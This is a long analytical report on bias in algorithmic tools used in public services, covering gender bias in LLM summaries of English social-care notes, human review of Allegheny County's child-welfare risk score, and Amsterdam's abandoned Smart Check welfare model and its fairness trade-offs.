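Four models summarised both versions. Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024. Each model ran at six maximum-length settings, for a total of 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. LSE's announcement of the study, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), calls these 29,616 pairs, but there were 14,808 pairs.

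### What Gemma dropped and reworded

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. For example, it used words about physical health 13,696 times for women and 13,618 times for men. Gemma showed larger differences than any of the other three models, including the two from 2019. The table shows how often certain words appeared in Gemma's summaries, 3,702 for each sex.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
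|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Summaries contained an average of 3.9 physical health terms for women and 4.1 for men, a difference that is statistically significant but not large. The differences in wording are bigger. Gemma used "unable" 35% more often for men than for women, and "complex" 59% more often.

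A language model summarised the same care note about an 84-year-old living alone twice, once with the person as a man and once as a woman. In the first summary, he had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The second read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both summaries might be defensible readings of the note, but a manager who could arrange only one visit that day would probably choose the man.

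Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man ("Mr Smith has care needs"), which explains the difference in how often it used the word "text". This makes some of the other counts harder to interpret. Gemma said more about the men themselves and also used "able" more often for men (848 against 689), so it did not simply portray men as frail and women as capable. When a summary has a strict word limit, an opening sentence about the document presumably also leaves less room for the person's needs.

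The gap in health terms more likely arises because the models omit women's illnesses than because they invent illnesses for men. Rickman searched the notes and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary contained a diagnosis missing from the note. In one pair of summaries, the man went into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

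Rickman also used two programs that rate how positive or negative a text sounds, and both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. Because care depends on need, a woman may lose out if her summary makes her situation sound better than it is. But the ratings deserve little weight. The two programs' scores hardly correlated with each other, and Rickman excluded a third program because it rated otherwise identical notes differently depending on the person's sex.

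### How much the experiment can support

Llama 3 also prepared the notes, but that probably doesn't explain why it came out as the fair model. It could have subtly changed a person's condition along with the pronouns, and the check on sentence lengths would not catch one adjective replacing another. But all four models received the same pairs, so any such change should have made Llama 3's own summaries differ too. Rickman also repeated the test on about 400 artificial case notes and again found significant differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

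The experiment's more serious limits come from the models and notes it used. Its versions of Llama 3 and Gemma were small, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Rickman could run them on secure hardware without sending anyone's records elsewhere. The notes were far shorter than a full care file and came from one authority.

The study also did not measure care decisions. Social workers normally meet the person, which should correct some false impressions, but Rickman thinks it is optimistic to expect a meeting to correct them all. A direct test would randomly give each social worker either the male or the female summary and ask how many hours of care they would approve. Without such a test, the claim that women would get less care is plausible but unproven.

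The study also does not compare AI summaries with human ones. Social workers may describe men and women differently too, and a model could reduce or increase that difference. *Beyond Time Saved*, an article proposing a framework for evaluating AI-written clinical notes, points out that clinicians' notes use stigmatising terms more often for patients from minority backgrounds. A council choosing between a model and an overworked social worker needs to know how biased each is.

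### Which models councils use

LSE's announcement said that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that it was unclear which models. Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* went further and reported that the systems these authorities use were systematically underplaying women's health concerns. The study does not support this, because Rickman tested models, not the products councils had bought.

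The little that councils have published suggests that they don't use Gemma. Newcastle names an OpenAI model for its summaries, and so does Lambeth Council's *Magic Notes privacy notice*. But these are only two councils, both with the same supplier, and neither document gives the exact version of the model, which can change without any action by the council.

Google said its teams would examine the findings, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025). Technology Magazine reports that Google never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes, and that the company noted Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already available. That is a fair point, but it does not show that the newer model is better, since Gemma was five years newer than BART and T5 and did worse than both.

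### Tests of other models and other groups

The most reassuring result comes from a study with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o short requests, for example for a loan or for welfare, each with arguments for and against. They varied the applicant's age, sex and ethnic or national background. After the models summarised the requests, they masked any words that revealed these characteristics and had the model decide each request from the summary alone. If a summary had favoured one group, the decisions should have shifted.

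The models' summaries showed minimal evidence of bias, apart from significant age differences in GPT-3.5's English ones. The same models were clearly biased when they decided on the original requests, often favouring women, younger people and African Americans. This suggests that summarising may be a safer use than deciding. However, the requests averaged only 120 words, which left the models little to omit, and none came from a care record.

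Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had three small open models summarise much longer and more personal material, interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans told their life stories. When the researchers told the models that the speaker was a Black man, all three listed personal growth or self-awareness among his values less often. The interview was the same with and without this information, so the change must come from the models.

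Psychologists who read eight of the interviews in full found that the summaries often left out painful events. One omitted a brother's death, and another omitted a woman's detailed account of being molested as a child. One man described doing well at school before family circumstances contributed to his addiction, but the summary stated that his whole life had revolved around addiction. A social worker who read only the summary would know much less about what might help him.

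One of the three models was Llama 3.1, a close successor to the model that passed Rickman's test. The psychologists judged that it introduced racial stereotypes into about a fifth of its summaries of Black speakers and none of those of white speakers. Eight interviews are too few to establish the exact share, and many of the measured shifts in the wider study were small. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model as fair in general because it passed one test on gender. The psychologists also rated the summaries of men as less faithful than those of women, so women were not always the ones disadvantaged.

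There is more research on medical advice than on summaries. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests in which models ranked the urgency of emergency patients. Across five commercial models, changing the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. In another test it cites, details such as homelessness and substance use harmfully changed a patient's priority, but race and insurance status did not. This is some of the closest evidence on social class, but giving advice is a different task from summarising. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, by Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), also tested advice rather than summaries, and found bias in GPT-4o's answers about care for seriously ill people.

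Rickman's finding has therefore not been tested on the models councils use today. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on a later version of Gemma or a current OpenAI model, or a similar experiment that varied ethnicity, dialect or class in English care records.

### Errors before the summary begins

A transcription tool can introduce bias before the language model has any text to summarise. *Beyond Time Saved*, a separate article about nursing with the same main title, describes an American test of four speech recognition systems on conversations between nurses and patients at home. All four performed significantly worse for Black patients than for White ones, especially on emotional and social language. Newcastle uses one of the four, Whisper, as its backup system, though accents there differ from those in the test.

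Newcastle lists strong accents and atypical language as a risk, and cites Beam's figure of 98% transcription accuracy as one of its safeguards. Average accuracy can be this high even when the software is much less accurate for some speakers. If it got 99% of words right for nine speakers in ten and 89% for the tenth, the average would still be 98%, but the tenth speaker's error rate would be eleven times as high as the others'. The council's description includes no separate accuracy figures by accent and no comparison of summaries by sex or ethnicity.

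For its report *Scribe and Prejudice*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland during 2025. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on adult social care, interviewees said AI transcription tools made errors with accents and dialects and produced notes that made people's words more formal. The more formal wording could matter for class as well as dialect, because a person's own account of a bad week may end up sounding like an official's. Interviews can show that these problems occur but not how often. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports the institute's view that current approaches to evaluation are "limited and light-touch".

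### Why a reader cannot see what is missing

If a summary says Mrs Smith had "health complications" after a fall, the statement is true, but a manager reading it cannot tell that the original note mentioned delirium. The same words would fit a mild infection. An invented fact is easier to catch because it may contradict something else in the file or something the reader knows about the person. For example, CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records, which a social worker who knew the person might well question.

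The social worker who held the conversation has the best chance of noticing an omission, because she may remember what was said. But careful checking uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. CASCAIDr reports that checking took some social workers a few minutes and others up to an hour. Quick checks are risky because omissions are common. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial tools on British and American medical consultations, found omissions in 15.4% of notes.

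Colleagues who take over the case later were not at the meeting. In Newcastle, Beam keeps recordings and transcripts for at most 120 days. Unless the social worker also saved the transcript in the case system, someone reviewing Mrs Smith's care a year later will have only the summary and whatever else is on file.

Even a social worker who compares every summary with the full conversation will find only individual omissions, not the gender difference, because she never sees what the model would have written about the same person if their gender were different. An official who reviews a risk score, as in Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, can at least weigh it against other facts about the family. To find a pattern like Gemma's, a council or its supplier has to compare summaries of many pairs of records that differ only in gender, preferably before staff start using the tool and again whenever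 the model changes. Rickman has published the code and the artificial case notes, so a supplier could run a first test without using real records.

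## Human review of child welfare scores in Allegheny County

Human review can reduce inequality only if the reviewer notices when a score treats someone unfairly and is able and willing to overrule it. Agencies, including Britain's benefits department, often answer worries about biased software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is a good place to check whether reviewers catch and overrule unfair scores, because it has given outside researchers its data and let them watch staff at work. Its staff have used a risk score since August 2016 to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect.

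### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people. The *FY 2025-2026 Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025), published by the county's Department of Human Services, reports 15,000 calls about children a year. Many concern a need such as housing, not abuse. State law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse. In the other cases, mostly allegations of neglect, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate, and they investigate about 44%.

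The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a statistical model that helps screeners decide whether to investigate a report. It predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). It gives every child in the household a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, but the screener sees only the highest one.

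A screener records the allegation, looks up the family's records and then runs the tool. If the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the screen shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. A supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and all the children are at least seven, the default is not to investigate, but staff can choose to investigate without approval. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

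The model predicts removal from home, which caseworkers and a judge decide. If they removed Black children too readily in the past, the model learned to predict more removals of Black children. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped this prediction because, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024), a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

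### Whose lives are in the records

The model uses earlier reports to child welfare, court and jail records, data from other county systems and the child's birth record. It does not use race. The first version also used records of public assistance and of treatment in the public mental health and addiction system (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). The second version dropped the public assistance records.

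Suppose two mothers have had treatment for addiction. Maria went to a publicly funded clinic, so the county has a record of it. Claire's private insurance paid for hers, so the county has none. If a neighbour makes the same complaint about both, the model may give Maria the higher score because it has more information about her. Removing public assistance from the model's inputs does not solve this, since other public records remain. The model also uses past reports, so a report that led to no action could still raise a family's next score.

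Some of the difference may not be bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty increases the risk of maltreatment, so poorer families might have higher scores on average even if the county had complete information about every family. But this doesn't justify giving Maria a higher score than Claire.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

In the tool's first months, a technical fault gave it some wrong inputs, often zeros for families that did have a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to examine whether staff resisted mistaken scores. It compared the scores staff saw with those the tool should have shown. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, all cases where staff had a choice.

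Staff paid attention to the tool, but they did not rely on it alone. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the rate for families in the highest-risk category rose from 58% to 71%. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and only about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to open a case, compared with 15% in the second.

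Staff were not as good at catching scores that were too high. When the screen wrongly showed a family in the mandatory category, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all families shown with that label. This is the more worrying error for unequal treatment, because a family with a long public record might get an unjustifiably high score.

The study does not show that staff knew the scores were wrong. A family at truly high risk probably also had a worrying phone call or file, and a screener who gave weight to these would have made the right decision without suspecting the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Staff therefore seem to have corrected many individual decisions while the tool went on producing wrong scores.

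Staff could also still open the original records and had learned to judge them before the score existed, an advantage that may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of the same kind of decision, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool.

### Staff, the tool, and both together

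Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened to racial disparities if the county had let the tool decide alone which families to investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with better data from the county. The table gives the corrected shares of children whose families staff investigated, or would have investigated if the tool had decided alone.

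| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The hypothetical rule investigates everyone with a score of at least 15, which is 58% of all children and more than staff investigated. The gap between Black and White children would persist under a higher threshold. The researchers' figures show that 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children were in the mandatory category, for a removal score of 18 or more. A rule that investigated only these children would reach far fewer families than staff did, with a gap of 11.7 points.

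Interviews help explain how staff reduced the gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of the research, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents more often have such old records, discounting those records narrows the gap even if the worker never thinks about race.

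The corrected data also reversed one of the original results. Cheng and colleagues had found the tool alone more accurate than staff using it (51.0% versus 46.5%). In the new analysis, staff were slightly more accurate (50.4% versus 48.4%), and the researchers no longer conclude that either is more accurate.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead studied the tool's introduction in August 2016. They used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate, and compared the gap between reports involving Black and White children before and after the introduction. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The tool's introduction reduced this gap by 3.3 points overall, and by 6 points, or 65%, among the families with the highest scores. The gap in removals within three months also roughly halved,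 though the best-controlled estimate is only weakly significant.

This design assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The researchers found no clear trend in the gap before the county introduced it, which supports the assumption. They also found that the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, while the reduction among high-risk families lasted. Two of the three authors built the tool and still work with the county, a conflict of interest they disclose.

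### Do the findings conflict?

Cheng and colleagues credit the staff because staff with the tool did better than the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool because staff with the tool did better than staff alone. Both can be right, but the studies differ on the size of the improvement since 2016. The gap fell by only 0.7 points in the corrected table, although those data start in 2015, count children instead of reports and do not adjust for other changes.

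Inequality also has two sources. The county may treat families with the same score differently, and Black families may have higher scores to begin with. The high-risk default mainly addresses the first. It made staff more consistent and, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, probably led them to investigate high-risk White families they had previously left alone. But even if the county treated everyone with the same score identically, by investigating all children in the mandatory category and no others, it would investigate 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children. That difference can shrink only if someone questions the scores themselves.

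The studies therefore support opposite policies. The county would want staff to override fewer high scores to make treatment consistent, but more to correct for unequal records, provided staff choose the right scores to override.

Narrowing the gap by investigating more White families is an improvement only if the investigations help. Rittenhouse and colleagues offer some evidence that investigations were better targeted. The share of all reports that led to an investigation confirming nothing fell from 24.8% to 20.2% for Black children and from 21.7% to 17.8% for White children. The share that staff dismissed but that were followed by a removal within six months also fell for both groups. However, removal is also an official decision, so it does not prove that a child was in danger.

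### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence on what such a tool adds comes from a Colorado county with a similar model. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned which households' scores were available to staff. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree on a decision. The highest score, 20, meant a 48% chance of removal from home.

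Children whose households had been assigned a visible score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score saved them work piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The tool could not assess what had changed, because the new allegation was not among its features.

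The results on race are much less certain. In the group without scores, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar risk. With scores, that gap largely disappeared. But the sample included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by at least half, but this could be due to chance. An earlier version of the study reported a highly significant result because of a software error.

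The trial tested the effect of giving staff a score. It did not test the effect of adding staff to a system that would otherwise decide alone, because such a trial was not legally or practically possible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the tool would have performed by itself, and concluded that staff with the tool would be more effective and fairer than the tool alone, particularly to Hispanic and low-income families. This finding supports human review, but like Cheng and colleagues' comparison, it rests on a simulation.

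### The critics' audit and the county's reply

In 2023 Gerchick and colleagues, working with the American Civil Liberties Union, published an audit of the Allegheny tool. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the audit found that the tool resulted in higher investigation rates for Black families and higher risk scores for households with disabled residents. Records from the public mental health system could contribute to these households' higher scores.

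Showing only the household's highest score probably also affects Black families more, because reports involving Black children tend to include more children. If each child independently had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of triggering the default, compared with 15% for a family with one child. The real difference is smaller because siblings' scores are usually similar.

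Allegheny County did not cite the audit in its 2024 review of research, but it responded to the general charge under the heading "The AFST is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". It relied on an early draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which put the reduction for the highest-risk families at 83%, but the published figure is 65%. The county also argued that staff without the tool did badly, investigating almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissing one in four of the highest-risk. This argument is partly circular because the tool's own scores determine which cases count as high or low risk.

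The county is right that the alternative to the tool is fallible people. But the complaint about unequal scores still holds even if the tool is better than the old process. The county could keep the tool and reduce that inequality by changing the features it uses or how it combines siblings' scores.

### When reviewers go along with the system

Other research is less encouraging. It describes *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's advice despite available information that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. Earlier studies they cite, including some of pilots, found that complex tasks and time pressure make people more likely to over-rely on a system.

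In an experiment published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their decisions were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and needed guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

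This result is not surprising, because a bias that runs across many cases is hard to see in any one of them, as with the English care summaries. Participants may also have been less careful with invented cases than they would be with real children. Still, the professionals in this controlled test did not stop the discriminatory advice.

Overruling a system can increase inequality. Cheng and colleagues cite research on American judges who received risk scores when deciding on bail. The judges' decisions with the scores were more racially unequal than both their earlier decisions and the system's recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues, describing the same research, report that judges more often overruled low and moderate scores when the defendant was Black. Staff in Allegheny used their discretion in ways that helped Black families, but staff in another office could do the opposite.

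### What a reviewer needs

These differences suggest some conditions for useful review, although no experiment has varied them one at a time. The most important is probably that the reviewer has information the system does not. An Allegheny screener has the caller's account and can open the original records, and in Colorado the team heard the allegation before seeing the score. A reviewer who sees only a score and the data behind it can do little more than guess whether to trust the score.

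The reviewer also needs time to use that information. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, and an agency that wants a tool to speed up the work, as Austria's did, leaves reviewers less time to question the tool's results.

Formal authority to overrule a tool is not enough either. Counsellors in the Polish employment offices had it but hardly ever changed a job seeker's category. Allegheny's supervisors did use theirs, overruling about a quarter of mandatory investigations in an early study. But Allegheny County DHS cites interviews in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. The rules also make it harder to overrule a high score than a low one, because a screener needs approval to spare a high-scoring family an investigation but not to investigate a low-scoring one.

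Finally, reviewers need to find out whether they were right. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before the tool, screeners almost never learned what happened to a family after their recommendation. The county has since planned tailored feedback on overrides. Feedback on individual cases would help staff judge danger, but they also need override rates by race, disability and income to see whether they overrule scores more readily for one group than another.

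### Who answers for the decision

Human review is also supposed to ensure that someone is responsible. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn of *ethics sinks*, arrangements in which responsibility is lost because people attribute it to software that cannot bear it.

Their argument starts from the chain of command in government, in which each official answers to a superior and those at the top answer to elected politicians. This works because officials care about their jobs, reputations and freedom, so the prospect of punishment can change what they do. Software has no such lasting concerns, since its operators can alter or delete anything that makes it respond to a penalty. People who say "the algorithm decided" are therefore blaming something that nobody can hold to account.

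Allegheny might investigate a mother largely because of an old jail record. The screener could say that they followed the default, the supervisor that they saw no reason to depart from it, the developers that their tool only advises, and the county's managers that they left the decision to staff. Each defence is reasonable, so the mother would have nobody to complain to. A person can also be unfairly blamed for a system they could not really control, and Schmitz and Bryson mention the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position. A screener who trusted a wrong score during the technical fault might have been one example.

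Bureaucracies that use paper spread responsibility too, and Schmitz and Bryson accept that officials have always faced little blame for following the rules. They argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions, and that an agency can avoid them by keeping clear lines of human accountability, letting staff verify that a system works correctly, and using AI only where it does not weaken the agency's legitimacy or its ability to look after the public's long-term interests. Their argument is philosophical, not empirical, but it is consistent with a finding cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues that people rely less blindly on a system when they must answer for the result.

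Clear accountability in Allegheny would mean naming a manager who is responsible for the threshold, the features and the highest-score rule. A screener can reasonably be held responsible for one family's case, but not for a gap that the design creates across thousands of families.

### The tool in 2026

The county still appears to use the tool. Allegheny County DHS's undated public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense as supporting screeners and supervisors. The page says the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years", which is misleading because the model predicts court-ordered removal from the home. A screener who takes the score as a measure of harm may be less willing to overrule it.

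Los Angeles County and several counties in Colorado have introduced similar tools. Oregon stopped using one and California's state government abandoned plans for another, both partly because of concerns about race. Rittenhouse and colleagues caution other agencies against assuming that Allegheny's results will apply to them.

These findings may no longer describe Allegheny. The decisions that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed end in September 2019, and those in the other two Allegheny studies end earlier. Many of the screeners in those studies had learned the job before the tool arrived in August 2016, whereas anyone hired since then has always had a score to consult.

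## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam tried to remove inequality from its model before using it, whereas Allegheny County left staff to correct unequal scores. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, which picked out welfare applications for investigation, and tested the model for bias at each stage. It cancelled the project in November 2023, after a live pilot in which the model treated groups unequally and did barely better than the staff it was supposed to replace.

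The officials knew what had happened with childcare benefits, and Amsterdam itself had once used a crude scorecard that counted gender and parenthood as risk factors. They wanted to show that a city could do better.

### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. The first payment may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

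The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial screening of applications. The model was meant to send fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of them having real errors in their applications. It also had to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) stresses that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

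According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city planned to have one employee check whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another investigate, and a third decide on the application.

### Fifteen features and 3,400 old investigations

Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier welfare benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes.

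They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that calculates each feature's contribution separately and adds them together. An employee can see, for instance, that an applicant's four addresses raised her score and her lack of savings lowered it. This helps when an applicant disputes a flag, but employees cannot tell from these contributions whether the model flags one group more than another.

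The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively, so the model could learn their biases.

The past cases used to train the model also differed greatly from ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Among applications like the past cases, such a score might mean a 56% chance that the case deserved investigation. If only 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and they otherwise resemble the past cases, the same score means a chance of about 9%. For this reason, a model can rank people quite well and still flag far too many of them.

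### Asking the people it would check

The project won approval from the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, but not from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who spoke for the people the model would score.

City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response to its comments, the developers reduced the number of variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

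The arithmetic partly supports the council. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent and the city investigates 70, at least 40 of the people investigated have committed no fraud, however good the selection. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes that would later turn into debts, and that the caseworkers' own selection had the same problem. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too afraid of another scandal. Even if he was right, their fear does not weaken the objection about proportionality.

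The city went ahead with the model. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, a guide for city staff, describes the council's contribution as "valuable input" on the design and use of the model, but does not mention the demand to stop. The guide also tells staff to be clear from the start about what participants can influence. In practice, the council could influence which features the model used but not whether the city should have one.

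This is defensible, because only elected politicians, not an advisory committee, have a mandate to veto city policy. But Amsterdam's elected city council first heard about the project in March 2023, the month officials had originally planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. By then the developers had spent years on the model, and neither the people it would check nor their representatives had voted on the idea.

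The assembly later abolished the Participation Council by revoking its founding ordinance (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city's executive had proposed this on 12 December 2023, only weeks after Smart Check ended, but there is no known link between the two.

### The first test

In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, from May 2022, showed that leaving out nationality had not prevented bias. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

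The city also checked its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which agencies rarely do. They were biased too, but in the other direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, and the choice of definition matters a great deal here. The table gives figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

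| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate (of blameless people, share flagged) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (of flagged people, share blameless) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (of everyone, share both flagged and blameless) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Implied base rate | about 47% | about 60% |
| Implied true positive rate (of true cases, share flagged) | about 44% | about 59% |

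Base rates this high are typical of cases officials had already chosen for investigation, so the figures probably describe the city's historical data, not a normal week's applications.

Which group the model treated worse depended on the error measure. Non-Dutch applicants had a much higher false positive rate (the share of applicants wrongly flagged among those who should not have been), but Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate (the share of flags that were mistakes).

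The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, reasoning that it shows how the burden of needless investigations falls on each group, while the false discovery rate mostly measures how efficient the model is. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city only needs to investigate the people it flagged, without also having to know how many of the others were blameless.

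But the measure offers less protection than it seems to. A group with a higher base rate has a smaller share of blameless people, so if the model wrongly flags the same share of every group, a blameless person in that group is more likely to be flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, the same share as for Dutch applicants, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

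### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from the relation between a group's base rate (*p*), true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and false discovery rate (FDR). An example uses 1,000 Dutch applicants from the table.

1. About 471 of them are true cases (*p*), and the model flags 44% of these (TPR), which is 209 people.
2. Of all flagged people, 39.6% are blameless and 60.4% are true cases. So for each true case flagged there are 0.396 / 0.604 = 0.656 blameless people flagged, or 137 in all.
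3. There are 529 blameless people in the group (1 − *p*). The false positive rate is therefore 137 / 529, or 25.9%.

Written for any group, the same three steps give:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

For the non-Dutch group, the formula gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%, as in the table.

If a developer gives both groups the same false discovery rate and true positive rate, the last two factors are identical, but *p* / (1 − *p*) is still 0.89 for the Dutch group and 1.48 for the non-Dutch group. The non-Dutch group's false positive rate must then be 1.67 times as high, however well the model is built.

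*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) presented an equivalent formula during a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the formula implies that when these rates differ, an equally reliable rating must have unequal error rates of some kind.

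The result applies only when base rates differ and the model makes some false positives and catches some true cases. Under those conditions, the false discovery rate, the false positive rate and the true positive rate cannot all be equal across groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives the two exceptions as equal base rates and no false positives. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for scores instead of yes-or-no flags, where the exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. That theorem holds however someone arrives at the scores, so it would have applied to Amsterdam's caseworkers too.

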